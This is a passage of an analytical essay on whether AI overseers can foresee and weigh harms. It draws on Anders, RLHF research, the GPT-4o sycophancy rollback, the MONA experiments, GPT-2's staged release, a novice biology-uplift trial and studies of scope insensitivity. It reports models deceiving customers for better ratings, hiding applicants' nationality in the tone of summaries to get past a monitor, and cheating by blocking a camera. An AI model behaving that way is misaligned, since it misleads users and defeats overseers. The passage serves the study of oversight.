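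Eden's history suggests that effects left out of the first auditing standards may come to seem unmeasurable, as fire damage did, because staff, software and years of data will build up around the effects that are measured. A standard that covers dangerous abilities but not the combined effects of millions of ordinary uses could remain in place long after people recognised the omission. Regular searches for effects that nobody yet counts would offer some protection, if done by people whose budgets don't depend on the results.

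### Who benefits from the gap

In *Günther Anders' Undiscovered Critical Theory of Technology*, Fuchs gives Anders a political and economic reading, connecting the Promethean gap to Karl Marx's idea of commodity fetishism, in which people see goods for sale but not the labour and social relations behind them. Fuchs thinks people now treat "big data" similarly, marvelling at what computers can do and overlooking who owns them and who profits. His examples include health services that use data to decide which patients are wealthy enough to treat. The people who make such decisions could imagine the consequences and still go ahead, because the decisions serve them.

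Fuchs also retells a story from Anders's 1956 book, in which General Douglas MacArthur used a computer to calculate whether the United States should intervene in Korea. The computer received only data that "did not offer any resistance to quantification". American war planners left out fire for much the same reason, because it was hard to quantify. This explanation fits deaths less well, because the Joint Chiefs found them easy to count.

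This reading helps explain why a company might redact evidence that could help its competitors. It explains the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra less easily, unless OpenAI thought that a deceptive model would be bad for business. That could well be true, but if releasing a model and withholding it both count as evidence of the profit motive, the theory cannot predict which a company will do.

Anders would have rejected a choice between organisations and imagination. Van Munster and Sylvest describe his gap as the predicament of people who are tied to specialised tasks and unaware of the larger whole. On this account, dividing up the work prevents everyone who contributes to an effect from seeing it, even if nobody conceals anything. Burr suggests that SIOP-62 was essentially a stack of "strike timing sheets", which set out when each bomber or missile crew had to reach its target to avoid being destroyed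 by another American weapon. A planner could get every sheet right without seeing how many people the plan would kill.

Anders could make the same complaint about safety teams and auditors, since each new office may add another specialised task. A rater scores answers, a tester measures deception and an auditor confirms that the tester followed the procedure. A defender of the organisational view can reply that a company should make one person responsible for the whole and give her the power to stop a release. But she would need to know what the system will do once people use it, and nobody can forecast that, however the company is organised.

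## Can evaluators foresee what an AI system will do in the world?

An overseer has to approve or refuse before the effects occur, so she relies on a forecast, even if she never states it. The forecast may be wrong because she lacks a fact that somebody could find out for her, such as that a pharmacy's software uses a hospital's old records. It may also be wrong because she cannot work out what follows from the facts, even when she has all the relevant ones. Better tests would help with the first problem but much less with the second, which would probably get worse as AI systems became more capable.

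### Rating advice before anyone acts on it

When AI companies train chatbots on people's ratings (reinforcement learning from human feedback), people usually give those ratings as soon as the conversation ends. But the value of advice depends on what happens when someone follows it, so raters are judging how well they expect the advice to work. A chatbot can raise those expectations by giving better advice or by making the same advice sound better.

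*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tests the effect of training a chatbot on immediate ratings, using a simulated online shop. In one example, a customer wants the cheapest television with 8K resolution. Two sets have it, at $1,860 and $1,438. A third costs $1,010, but the shop's data, which only the chatbot can see, does not specify its resolution. After this training, the chatbot claimed that the $1,010 set had 8K, and the simulated customer bought it.

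Expected value makes the reason easiest to see. Let *U*(*a*, *s*) be the benefit of buying product *a* when the facts about the products are *s*.

- Immediate rating: the average of *U*(*a*, *s*), with *s* drawn from what the customer believes after the conversation.
- Hindsight rating: the average of *U*(*a*, *s*), with *s* drawn from a separate simulation of the outcome.

The chatbot can raise the customer's immediate rating without helping her, because its claims shape her beliefs. The simulation does not include those claims, so the chatbot can only raise the hindsight rating by leading her to a better purchase.

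Liang and colleagues therefore had a second AI model simulate the purchase and show whether the product met the customer's requirement before anyone rated the conversation. During training, an AI model also replaced the human rater. In a separate check, it preferred the same shop as the majority of 30 people in all ten scenarios.

A customer's actual benefit was 0 if they bought nothing and −1 if the product lacked the required feature. Otherwise it was the cheapest suitable price divided by the price paid, so the $1,438 television would score 1 and the $1,860 one about 0.77. One chatbot trained on immediate ratings reached an average satisfaction of 0.97, on a scale from −1 to 1, while its customers' actual benefit fell to −0.71, which was worse than if they had bought nothing. With training on hindsight ratings, satisfaction was only 0.41 but benefit rose to 0.18. The same pattern appeared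 in restaurant recommendations and advice on courses.

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use one of two chatbots:

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction right after the decision (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

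People liked the two chatbots almost equally before they learned the outcome. A company that looked only at those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the honest one.

The "future" in this experiment was fairly easy to know, however, because the shop's data already recorded most of the relevant facts, and customers made mistakes because they couldn't see them. Nobody has comparable data for advice about a career or an investment. Liang and colleagues did find that a less accurate simulation, run by a much smaller model, still produced a benefit (0.12). Errors in the simulation matter less than one might expect, because the chatbot's answer does not influence them.

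The method also misses whatever the simulation leaves out. One customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and the shop had two that qualified, one for $770 and one for $950. A chatbot trained with hindsight told him that only the $950 machine was suitable. He would later learn that its racks adjusted, but he would learn nothing about the cheaper machine, so he had no reason to complain.

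Effects that arrive after the simulation ends are a further problem. Liang and colleagues prove that stopping after *N* steps can distort a comparison between two systems by at most

γ^(*N*+1) (*r*_max − *r*_min) / (1 − γ)

where *r*_max and *r*_min are the best and worst rewards possible in one step, and each step counts γ times as much as the one before. If γ is 0.9 and rewards run from 0 to 1, the distortion could be as large as 3.1 after ten steps but less than 0.05 after fifty. This is reassuring only if later effects really do matter less. Someone deciding whether to release a powerful model may be most worried about harm that takes years to appear, and the formula discounts such harm almost to nothing.

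### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI ran into the same difficulty in April 2025, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. On 24 and 25 April it rolled out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the new version was sycophantic, flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging impulsive actions.

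Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

The update generally looked good in OpenAI's standard evaluations before launch, including those of the model's behaviour, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. The safety evaluations that could block a launch mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but no launch test measured it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly identify sycophancy. OpenAI chose the users' approval over the testers' unease and launched the update.

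By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI's shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

The trial with users had the same weakness as the training, because OpenAI relied in both partly on whether people liked the model's answers. A model that had learned to win approval at the expense of good advice would easily pass such a trial. Asking the same users a few weeks later how the advice had turned out might have revealed the problem, but it would have delayed the launch.

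OpenAI later called the launch "the wrong call". It added tests for sycophancy, planned an optional early testing phase, and promised to block launches over deception, unreliability and similar faults, even when the only evidence was testers' impressions and the numbers looked good. Its decision 17 months later to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is at least consistent with that promise.

OpenAI's account also says that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, a change that is harder to test for. Flattery does more damage to someone deciding whether to leave a marriage than to someone choosing a font. A model's effects can therefore become more serious because people use it differently, even if the model itself hasn't changed.

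### Keeping to plans the overseer can follow

Although these examples seem to favor hindsight, some researchers at Google DeepMind think foresight is better for very capable systems. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a training method, "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", that deliberately relies on the overseer's foresight.

Their concern is with AI systems that take many steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an early step for everything it leads to. A system can therefore learn a plan that no person understands, or one in which an early step interferes with how somebody will evaluate a later one. Under MONA, each step earns only its immediate reward plus the overseer's approval:

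*r*_MONA = *r*_immediate + *r*_approval

The overseer's approval is her estimate of how useful the step will be later, which she must make without seeing what the step leads to. Rewards from later steps do not count towards earlier ones, so the system gains nothing by setting up a later trick. It can still learn long plans, but it only has an incentive to learn steps that earn an immediate reward or seem useful to the overseer.

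In one experiment, an AI model reviewed loan applications in two steps. It first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then read only the rewritten version and accepted or rejected it. A second AI model penalised any mention of nationality. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time.

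Under ordinary training, the model learned to pass on the applicant's nationality through the tone of its summary. It described a Welsh teacher's income of $61,468 and spending of $61,113 as a favourable ratio, but wrote that an English teacher with the same figures had "very little disposable income". The second step used this hint, and the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality. When the researchers changed only the nationality labels, its score fell sharply. A model trained with MONA scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the labels made no difference.

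The penalty for mentioning nationality probably did not cause the model to hide it. In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model under ordinary training still encoded nationality in the tone.

Farquhar and colleagues next based the reward on the actual result instead of approval of the first step. They had a fixed copy of the model finish each application, and rewarded the summary according to whether the copy made the right decision. The nationality hints came back because they helped the copy decide correctly. They object to hindsight ratings for this reason. An overseer who rewards good outcomes gives a system an incentive to produce them by means she would forbid if she noticed them.

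However, the two methods address different faults. Liang and colleagues set out to solve the problem of a single flattering answer. MONA does not address that problem, and Farquhar and colleagues would leave it to other methods, such as debate. A system trained with MONA also has an incentive to make its next step look better to the overseer than it is.

The method therefore depends on the overseer's foresight, though it need not be excellent. In a simple simulated game, an agent had to push one block into a hole, but could cheat by blocking the camera's view of the hole and pushing in a second block. Farquhar and colleagues added random errors to the overseer's approval. Even with large errors, they could find a setting in which the agent did the task well without cheating, although it then had to take more future rewards into account. Consistent errors would probably be worse than random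 ones, because an overseer who always overrates confident plans would teach the system to be confident.

She could get help from a research team or a prediction market, in which people bet on outcomes. But traders in the loan example might spot the hidden hints and correctly bet on a high score without telling her why.

MONA also has a drawback, which Farquhar and colleagues illustrate with the board game Go. In the second game of the AI system AlphaGo's match against the grandmaster Lee Sedol, AlphaGo's 37th move looked like a blunder to top players but later turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would not have approved that move in advance, so a system trained with MONA would have had great difficulty learning it. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose faults they thought developers could still detect and correct.

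A developer that adopted MONA would accept a less capable system in exchange for plans its overseers can follow, much as Bainbridge wanted plant computers to work at a speed operators could follow. Anders's rule that people should have only products whose effects they can answer for is similar, but he would have asked overseers to feel the effects as well as understand them.

### The fears about GPT-2

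Overseers can also overestimate harm. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually coherent text for its time. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the misuses the company feared, including misleading news articles, impersonation, faked social media posts and automated spam. OpenAI published only a much smaller version. It called this an experiment and admitted that it was not sure the decision was right.

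OpenAI then released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. It called this approach *staged release*, and according to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), it left time between versions to study the risks and benefits. In August, OpenAI said that misuse of the latest version, or a discovery by one of its research partners, might still change its plans for the full model.

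Reassuringly, people gave text from the full GPT-2 model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely more than the 6.72 they gave the next largest version. But researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. Even so, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" when it released the full model.

That evidence came from the smaller versions, and OpenAI acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat. Still, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* later gave GPT-2 as an example of treating a system with "outsized caution" relative to its apparent power. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, who had worked on the release and later led OpenAI's policy research, accused the company of rewriting its history.

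Jack Clark, another member of the GPT-2 team, thinks the problem was timing. Willison's *GPT-2 five years later* (2024) reports that Clark compared it to financial trading, where someone can be right about what will happen but wrong about when. By 2024, anyone could train a model of GPT-2's ability for about $20. After two years of offering later models to developers, OpenAI also found that misuse often differed from what it had feared most.

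In 2019, then, OpenAI imagined harms on a larger scale than GPT-2 seems to have caused, which is the reverse of Anders's gap.

### A laboratory trial in place of a guess

The fear that AI will help novices make biological weapons is much more serious, and researchers have tried to replace some of the guesswork with measurement. METR (2026) recounts that by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 was beating 94% of virology experts at troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. The natural inference was that a novice with such a model could do a good part of a virologist's work.

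Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked without human guidance on tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 participants to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and switched off the models' usual filters for dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet.

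The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks (growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus). Four people with AI and five without it succeeded. Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict them for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The group included virologists, biosecurity experts and "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions.

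| | Success with internet only | Success with AI and internet |
|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues' planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
| All forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists did worst, which is surprising if expertise helps people foresee effects. There were only 17 of them, so the differences between the groups are uncertain. Perhaps people who have done a procedure for years underestimate how hard it is for a beginner. Hong and colleagues had also consulted experts, and found the tasks considerably harder for novices than those experts had suggested.

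The trial could have missed a real benefit from AI. So few people finished that Hong and colleagues had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Participants with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. The best estimate is that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though anything from 0.74 to 2.62 times is plausible.

The result is also weak evidence about later models. Four new frontier models came out during the trial, according to METR. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, because models, tools and people's skill at using them will all improve. Two-fifths of the participants with AI never uploaded a picture of their work for the model to examine. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, where all the work was done on computers, novices with AI were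 about four times as accurate as those without it.

After Parry and colleagues told the forecasters the result, the forecasters' median prediction was that 7% of the AI group would succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. These figures are also guesses, and they could easily be too low, because the forecasters had learned that they overestimated the 2025 models.

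### The Collingridge dilemma

In 1980 David Collingridge, a researcher at the University of Aston, described a difficulty in controlling technology that is now known as the Collingridge dilemma. Early on, people can change a technology easily, but they do not know what its effects will be. By the time the effects are clear, businesses and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

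Software can ease the dilemma. OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update in about a day because it still controlled the model and hardly anyone depended on the new version yet. With GPT-2, it learned from smaller versions early on, while change was still easy. It could not have recalled the full model as it did the GPT-4o update, because anyone could download and keep a copy.

METR proposes running large trials like that of Hong and colleagues about twice a year, with quicker tests for each model in between. If a trial showed that a model already in use was more dangerous than expected, its developer could strengthen the safeguards. But this works only if the developer can still change the model and the harm in the meantime would be tolerable. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four over a year, so a developer may have released several more models before the results of such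 a trial are available.

The dilemma is worse for AI than for most technologies because the period in which change is easy may last only a few months. When the harm would be irreversible, as in the plans that worried Yudkowsky, the approver can rely only on her forecast and the evidence she can gather beforehand.

### Missing facts and limits of mind

One way to tell the two kinds of failure apart is to give people the missing fact and see whether they then judge well. The shoppers in the study by Liang and colleagues judged well once they learned what they had bought, and their satisfaction with the misleading chatbot dropped by more than a point. The forecasters were also missing a fact, and many lowered their estimates of biological risk when they learned it. Nobody could have supplied the missing fact about GPT-2 in February 2019, because it depended on what other people would later choose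 to do.

Missing information only partly explains OpenAI's failure with GPT-4o, because its staff knew that sycophancy was a risk and had heard that the model felt wrong. They gave more weight to favourable numbers than to an unease that nobody could quantify, much as American war planners preferred the blast damage they could calculate. A suitable test would probably have shown whether the model was sycophantic.

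AlphaGo's 37th move is the clearest example of a limit of mind. The experts who took the move for a blunder could see every stone and knew every rule, but they could not work out where it led. This limit may well be structural, because it persists despite expertise and would grow as systems planned further ahead. Tools might still overcome it, for example if another AI system could explain the move. The loan experiment was similar in that the monitor missed a hint in plain view in the summaries, but the monitor was an AI model, so the experiment shows less about people.

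This evidence supports Yudkowsky's argument more than Anders's. The experts misjudged the Go move because the game was complicated, and the move could harm nobody. The forecasters in Parry and colleagues' survey first estimated a 0.3% chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage, but that estimate doesn't measure how much the prospect troubled them.

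## Does concern keep pace with the number of people affected?

Someone can read an accurate forecast of 100,000 deaths and remain unmoved. Anders thought this was the normal reaction to a very large harm. Since the 1990s, psychologists and economists have run many experiments that bear on his claim. They typically tell different groups about the same harm at different sizes, then compare how much each group would pay, give or accept.

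### Three possible curves

Imagine a graph with the number of victims along the bottom and a person's total concern up the side. The curve could have one of three shapes:

- Concern rises in proportion to the number, so a hundred deaths matter a hundred times as much as one.
- Concern keeps rising but more and more slowly, so each further death counts for less than the one before. Psychologists call this psychophysical numbing.
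- Concern reaches a peak, perhaps as early as the first victim, and then falls. This is compassion collapse.

"Scope insensitivity" is a broader term for any response that changes little when the size of a harm changes greatly.

Anders's idea of the supraliminal holds only if concern falls as harms grow, nearly reaching zero for the largest. Numbing supports only his weaker claim that feeling lags far behind what people can do.

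In both numbing and collapse, people care less about each victim as the number of victims grows. An experiment that shows this decline is therefore not evidence of collapse unless total concern falls too.

### Birds, floods and an exponent

The best-known example of scope insensitivity is a study from the early 1990s, in which the economist William Desvousges and his colleagues asked roughly 1,200 shoppers in Atlanta what their households would pay to keep migratory birds from dying in uncovered ponds of waste oil. Some were told that 2,000 birds died each year, others 20,000 and others 200,000. The three groups' average answers were $80, $78 and $88, respectively.

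A simple formula makes it possible to compare results like these:

*V* = *kN*^*a*

Here *V* is what people would pay, *N* is the number of victims and *k* is a constant. If *a* is 1, payment is proportional to the number. If *a* is between 0 and 1 there is numbing, if it is 0 the number makes no difference, and if it is negative payment falls as the number rises. Dividing one result by another removes *k*, which gives

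*a* = ln(*V*₂/*V*₁) / ln(*N*₂/*N*₁)

For 2,000 and 200,000 birds, the exponent is ln(88/80) / ln(100), or about 0.02, so doubling the number of birds adds only 1.4% to the payment.

Many economists think the bird study proves much less than it seems to. For payments to rise in proportion to the number of birds, each household in the last group would have had to pay $8,000, far more than most could spare. The questionnaire also described the deaths as well under 1%, under 1% and about 2% of the bird population, so anyone who went by the percentages saw three small harms of similar size. In 1997 the economist Richard Carson reviewed the surveys that had tested whether people would pay more for a larger benefit, and found that in most of them they would.

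That is good evidence that people don't ignore numbers altogether. But a survey passes this test if people would reliably pay more, even if only slightly more. With an exponent of 0.1, they would pay 58% more for a benefit a hundred times as large. A big enough survey would easily detect that increase, though it is far from proportional.

Campbell-Meiklejohn and Cutler (2026), in *Diminished neural responses for greater numbers of lives at risk*, avoided the problem of household budgets by asking people to spend public money. Their 25 participants imagined being a British government minister with up to £100,000 for each of twelve projects to save people from floods. They were told not to spend more than necessary, because other causes could use the money.

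On average, participants gave £13,175 to save one person in Britain. To save 10,812 people, they gave £7.04 per person saved, or about £76,000 in total, so the exponent is 0.19. The £100,000 limit probably lowered the larger figure, but participants rarely reached it when few lives were at stake, and the exponent between one life and 32 is only 0.16. The results show strong numbing but no sign of collapse, since total spending rose with the number of lives.

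### Saving 4,500 people out of how many?

If concern flattens as numbers grow, saving the same number of people should seem less valuable in a larger disaster. Suppose concern grows as the square root of the number at risk (*a* = 0.5). Saving 4,500 people out of 11,000 lowers that square root from about 105 to 81, a drop of 24. Saving 4,500 out of 250,000 lowers it from 500 to about 495.5, a drop of less than 5. The same 4,500 lives would seem more than five times as valuable in the smaller disaster.

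In *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1996) reported that people value saving a given number of lives less when more lives are at risk, and named the effect psychophysical numbing. In *Numbing or sensitization?*, Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021) repeated two of the experiments with a total of 4,799 people in Britain and America. One experiment gave the original result in both runs. The other gave the opposite result in all three runs, with people preferring to save lives that were a smaller proportion of those at risk.

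The reversals were large enough that a larger sample would probably not erase them. Perhaps a disaster that threatens 250,000 people seems more urgent than one that threatens 11,000. Ziano and colleagues suggest that the result may depend on how people compare the options, what they know, their ideology and whether they put their own country first. Whatever the explanation, a fixed limit on feeling should not produce numbing under one procedure and the opposite under another.

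### One child or eight

Most of the evidence for collapse comes from appeals for charity. In *Compassion Fade*, Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues (2014) gave 107 Swedish students 70 kronor, showed them the names and photographs of children in need, and asked how much they would donate. The students gave an average of 24.9 kronor for one child, 23.4 for two and 21.3 for eight.

Total giving fell slightly between one child and eight, with an exponent of about −0.08. If it kept falling at that rate, which nobody has tested, donations would halve only at around ten thousand children. Even taken at face value, this result is far from showing no reaction at all.

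Donations also fell less between one child and two when the money was real. Students making hypothetical donations gave an average of 37.7 kronor for one child and 26.3 for two. Other students, who gave real money, averaged 24.5 and 21.5. This difference is statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which looks only for a change in the expected direction.

Västfjäll and colleagues measured the 107 students' feelings with electrodes on their faces. Activity in a muscle used for smiling, a sign of pleasant feeling, was highest for one child and much lower for two or eight. Activity in a muscle used for frowning did not fall, and was highest for eight. The drop in pleasant feeling seems to have reduced donations. But Anders thought horror and remorse hold people back from terrible acts, and this experiment gives no reason to think those feelings shrink as the number of people affected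 grows.

Larger groups of children did not always receive smaller donations. In a further experiment with hypothetical money, students offered 31.8 kronor for a single child and 20.0 for eight unrelated children, but 32.1 when the same eight appeared in one photograph as a family. The students' feeling for the children therefore can't have depended only on how many there were.

Two well-known earlier experiments found that people give more to help one victim than many, but neither result has held up well. In 2005 Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov found that people gave far more to save one sick child, identified by name and picture, than to save a group of eight, although the total cost of treatment was the same. In 2007 Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic found that an appeal about one hungry girl raised more money than statistics about millions of people.

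Hart, Lane and Chinn (2018), in *The elusive power of the individual victim*, point out that the appeal for the girl, unlike the statistics, also had a picture, told a story, explained how the money would help and concerned only a child. They wrote appeals without these differences, tested them in experiments with 924 and 1,085 people, and found no significant difference between appeals for one person in need and appeals for many.

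Other researchers repeated Kogut and Ritov's experiment with 1,835 Americans. Participants offered about the same hypothetical donations for one child as for eight, and felt about the same distress. They could offer at most $5, and in one group over a third offered the full amount, so the limit may have hidden a difference. But a reanalysis of 41 earlier results, corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive findings, also estimated the effect of identifying a victim at almost exactly zero.

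The failed replications are evidence against collapse, the claim that concern falls as the number of people affected rises, but they do not show that concern grows in proportion to that number. Someone who would give the same amount for eight children as for one has an exponent of zero. Their concern does not fall, but it is still insensitive to scope, so the replications do not count against scope insensitivity.

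Donating money is quite different from approving a dangerous plan. Västfjäll and colleagues studied something closer to approval by asking 559 students to choose between two responses to a derailed train that was leaking toxic chemicals. The safer plan would lead to either 40 or 60 deaths, with equal probability, for an average of 50. The riskier plan would lead to either 150 deaths or none, for an average of 75. About half the students chose the riskier plan, many because it might lead to no deaths.

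For another group, one named engineer would die even in the riskier plan's better outcome. That raised the average toll by only half a death, but the share choosing the plan fell to 34%. One participant wrote, "One specific death made it seem all too real." With three named engineers the share was 40%, a rise that could easily be due to chance. The students responded strongly to the first identifiable death and hardly at all to the next two, much as would be expected from numbing. A difference of 25 expected deaths between the plans had not deterred half of them.

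### What brain scans add

In *Brain imaging evidence for why we are numbed by numbers*, Ye, Heldmann and colleagues (2020) scanned 21 people while they listened to short news stories. A frontal brain area involved in taking another person's perspective was more active during stories about one person than during stories about many.

This was true of neutral stories, such as one about a museum guide who copied artwork, as well as upsetting ones. A different area, which researchers associate with sharing other people's feelings, responded to how upsetting a story was but not to how many people it involved. People may find it hard to take a crowd's perspective because a crowd does not have a single one. That would limit imagination in the way Anders thought, but it would not necessarily stop people from feeling.

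The 2026 study by Campbell-Meiklejohn and Cutler came closer to showing how concern changes as the number of people affected rises. Besides playing the minister, participants read 200 headlines in a brain scanner. The headlines described real people in danger, from one person to tens of thousands. When the people were in Britain, no part of the brain responded more strongly as the number rose, and many parts responded less. When they were abroad, the response was weak for one person, stronger for moderate numbers and weak again above 500. In comparable trials where participants might lose lottery credits, the response grew with the possible loss.

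Campbell-Meiklejohn and Cutler consider the results for Britain consistent with compassion collapse. They are the best experimental evidence for the supraliminal, though they come from only 25 young adults. But the same people, playing the minister, gave more money in total to save larger groups, so their decisions did not collapse even if their feelings did. Anders's argument requires both to collapse, because he thought that weaker feeling would remove the restraint on action.

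The scans also recorded how participants responded when they learned whether the people in each headline had lived or died. In three areas associated with distress at other people's pain, the difference between the responses to death and to survival grew with the number of victims. So large numbers seem to have dulled the response to a danger, but not to news of the deaths. This is a problem for overseers, who have to decide while the harm is still only a danger.

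### Approving a nuclear strike

In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, Sagan and Valentino tested a case much closer to Anders's own by asking Americans whether they would use a nuclear weapon against a city. In the scenario, as described in The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives* (2017), Iran attacks an American aircraft carrier, the United States invades, and the fighting stalls. The president can continue the invasion and lose 20,000 American soldiers, or bomb the Iranian city of Mashhad to shock the government into surrender.

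Sagan and Valentino found that 55.6% of respondents preferred to use the bomb when it would kill 100,000 civilians, and 47.7% when it would kill two million. At either death toll, just over 59% said they would support the president if he ordered the strike, whatever they themselves preferred.

Multiplying the deaths by twenty reduced the preference for bombing by about eight percentage points and made no difference to approval. This is extreme scope insensitivity, but concern did not collapse. If more victims made killing easier, as Anders claimed, more people should have preferred the larger strike.

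Anders could answer that both numbers are far beyond what anyone can imagine, so neither provokes a reaction and the two results should be nearly the same. The survey cannot rule this out, because it did not include a bomb that would kill one person or ten. But many respondents refused to use the bomb at all, so something must have restrained them, perhaps a moral rule against killing civilians, which people can follow without picturing the victims.

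*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* used the same scenario but varied the number of American soldiers at risk. Overall, 31.6% of respondents preferred a strike that would kill 100,000 Iranians, and 27.6% preferred one that would kill two million. Support varied much more with the number of American deaths. A little over 20% preferred the smaller strike when the war would kill 100 American soldiers, and 50% did when it would kill 40,000.

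The number of Iranian deaths mattered more when many Americans were also at risk. With 40,000 soldiers' lives at stake, support was 50% for the smaller strike but only 35.9% for the larger. Some respondents explained that they were comparing the two tolls, which let them judge a huge number without having to feel its size. They found it acceptable to kill 100,000 people to save 40,000, but not to kill two million.

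The study then asked everyone to choose between the two strikes and continuing the war. Among people who had previously seen only the larger strike, support for that strike fell from 27.6% to 5.1%. Once they could compare the two, they saw that two million deaths were far worse than 100,000. But total support for using a nuclear weapon rose to 40%, because 169 people who had wanted to continue the war now accepted the smaller strike, which one respondent described as "kind of like a bargain."

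Some people who chose the larger strike were not numb to the scale of the killing. Forty-five people who had first chosen to kill 100,000 civilians switched to killing two million when given that option, and many who favoured the larger strike were angry and wanted to punish Iran. CISAC's *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, a summary of a talk by Sagan, reports that the prospect of killing more civilians seemed to make respondents think of retribution and the victims' complicity to justify their choice. People who look for a justification have evidently reacted to the number of deaths. The problem is how they respond to it, and picturing the victims more clearly might not change that.

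Carpenter and Montgomery's *The Stopping Power of Norms* (2020) repeated one of Sagan and Valentino's main questions with variations and reached a more hopeful conclusion. It found that Americans strongly believe targeting civilians is wrong, and that a majority would probably oppose such an attack in real life. Answers to these questions depend on the wording and the alternatives, so the 59% figure is not a fixed measure of how Americans value Iranian lives.

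### A fault that harms one user in a thousand

A fault in an AI product that harms one user in a thousand will harm 100 people if the product has 100,000 users and a million people if it has a billion. An evaluator who looks only at the rate will see 0.1% in both cases.

A small percentage can represent a surprisingly large number of people. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so this was about 1.2 million people. The estimate does not show that ChatGPT caused any of their distress, but a small change in how the model responded could have affected more than a million vulnerable people in a week.

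Suppose the evaluator does convert the rate into a number of people, and her concern grows with an exponent of 0.19, as in the flood experiment. She will then be nearly six times as concerned about a million victims as about 100, although the harm is ten thousand times as large. If she would delay the smaller product for a week to fix the fault, she would delay the larger product for less than six weeks. With the exponent from the bird survey, she would delay the larger one for about eight and a half days.

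Nobody has measured such an exponent for people who evaluate AI, so these figures are only illustrations. But any exponent below 1 means the shortfall grows as a product gains users. An evaluator's decisions would get worse with scale even if she were just as careful each time and the model were no cleverer. Anders's account of a widening gap fits AI well here, and numbing alone is enough to widen it.

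Numbing could also lead a company to fix the wrong faults. An engineer might be able to prevent 90% of the harm from the smaller product, which would spare 90 people, or 10% of the harm from the larger one, which would spare 100,000. The 90% reduction sounds much more impressive, though it spares far fewer people. The replications by Ziano and colleagues make it hard to predict how often evaluators would make this mistake, but a company could avoid it by reporting the number of people spared as well as the percentage.

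### From donors to professional overseers

Studies of donors probably exaggerate how insensitive an overseer would be to the scale of a harm. Most of the participants in these experiments were students or members of the public, and many were deciding about gifts. Donors do not owe a charity more because its appeal mentions more children, and they may have decided in advance to give $20 to something that day. An overseer has a duty to take scale into account, and she can ask for an estimate, use a calculator and consult colleagues.

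The flood experiment is more relevant because participants had an official role and a public budget, but they were not actual officials, and training might have raised their exponent considerably. These studies did not compare specialists with lay people, so they cannot settle whether expertise helps, which is one test of a structural limit. They provide a little more evidence about incentives, since real money seems to have reduced the effect of adding a second child without quite eliminating it.

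Professionals also have one disadvantage, because evaluators usually consider one release at a time, much as respondents in the nuclear surveys at first saw only one strike. People find it hardest to judge a large number when they have nothing to compare it with. A company could show an evaluator the expected harm from the last few releases next to the forecast for the new one. If this made her as sensitive to scale as comparing strikes made the survey respondents, the limit on weighing would fail the test of tools, at least for harms that somebody has already estimated.

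But whoever chooses the comparison can influence her decision. A developer that presented a risky release next to a riskier one might persuade her to approve a release she would have refused on its own, as happened to the 169 people who accepted the smaller bomb. She would be safer if the options always included not releasing the model, and if somebody outside the developer's product team chose the others.

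## Do people keep checking a system that is usually right?

Even an overseer who could foresee a harm and weigh it properly would have to look at the request. Most requests are harmless, and developers work hard to make harmful ones even rarer. In the early 1990s, psychologists studying cockpit automation began to measure how the rarity of problems affects people's attention.

### Watching four gauges

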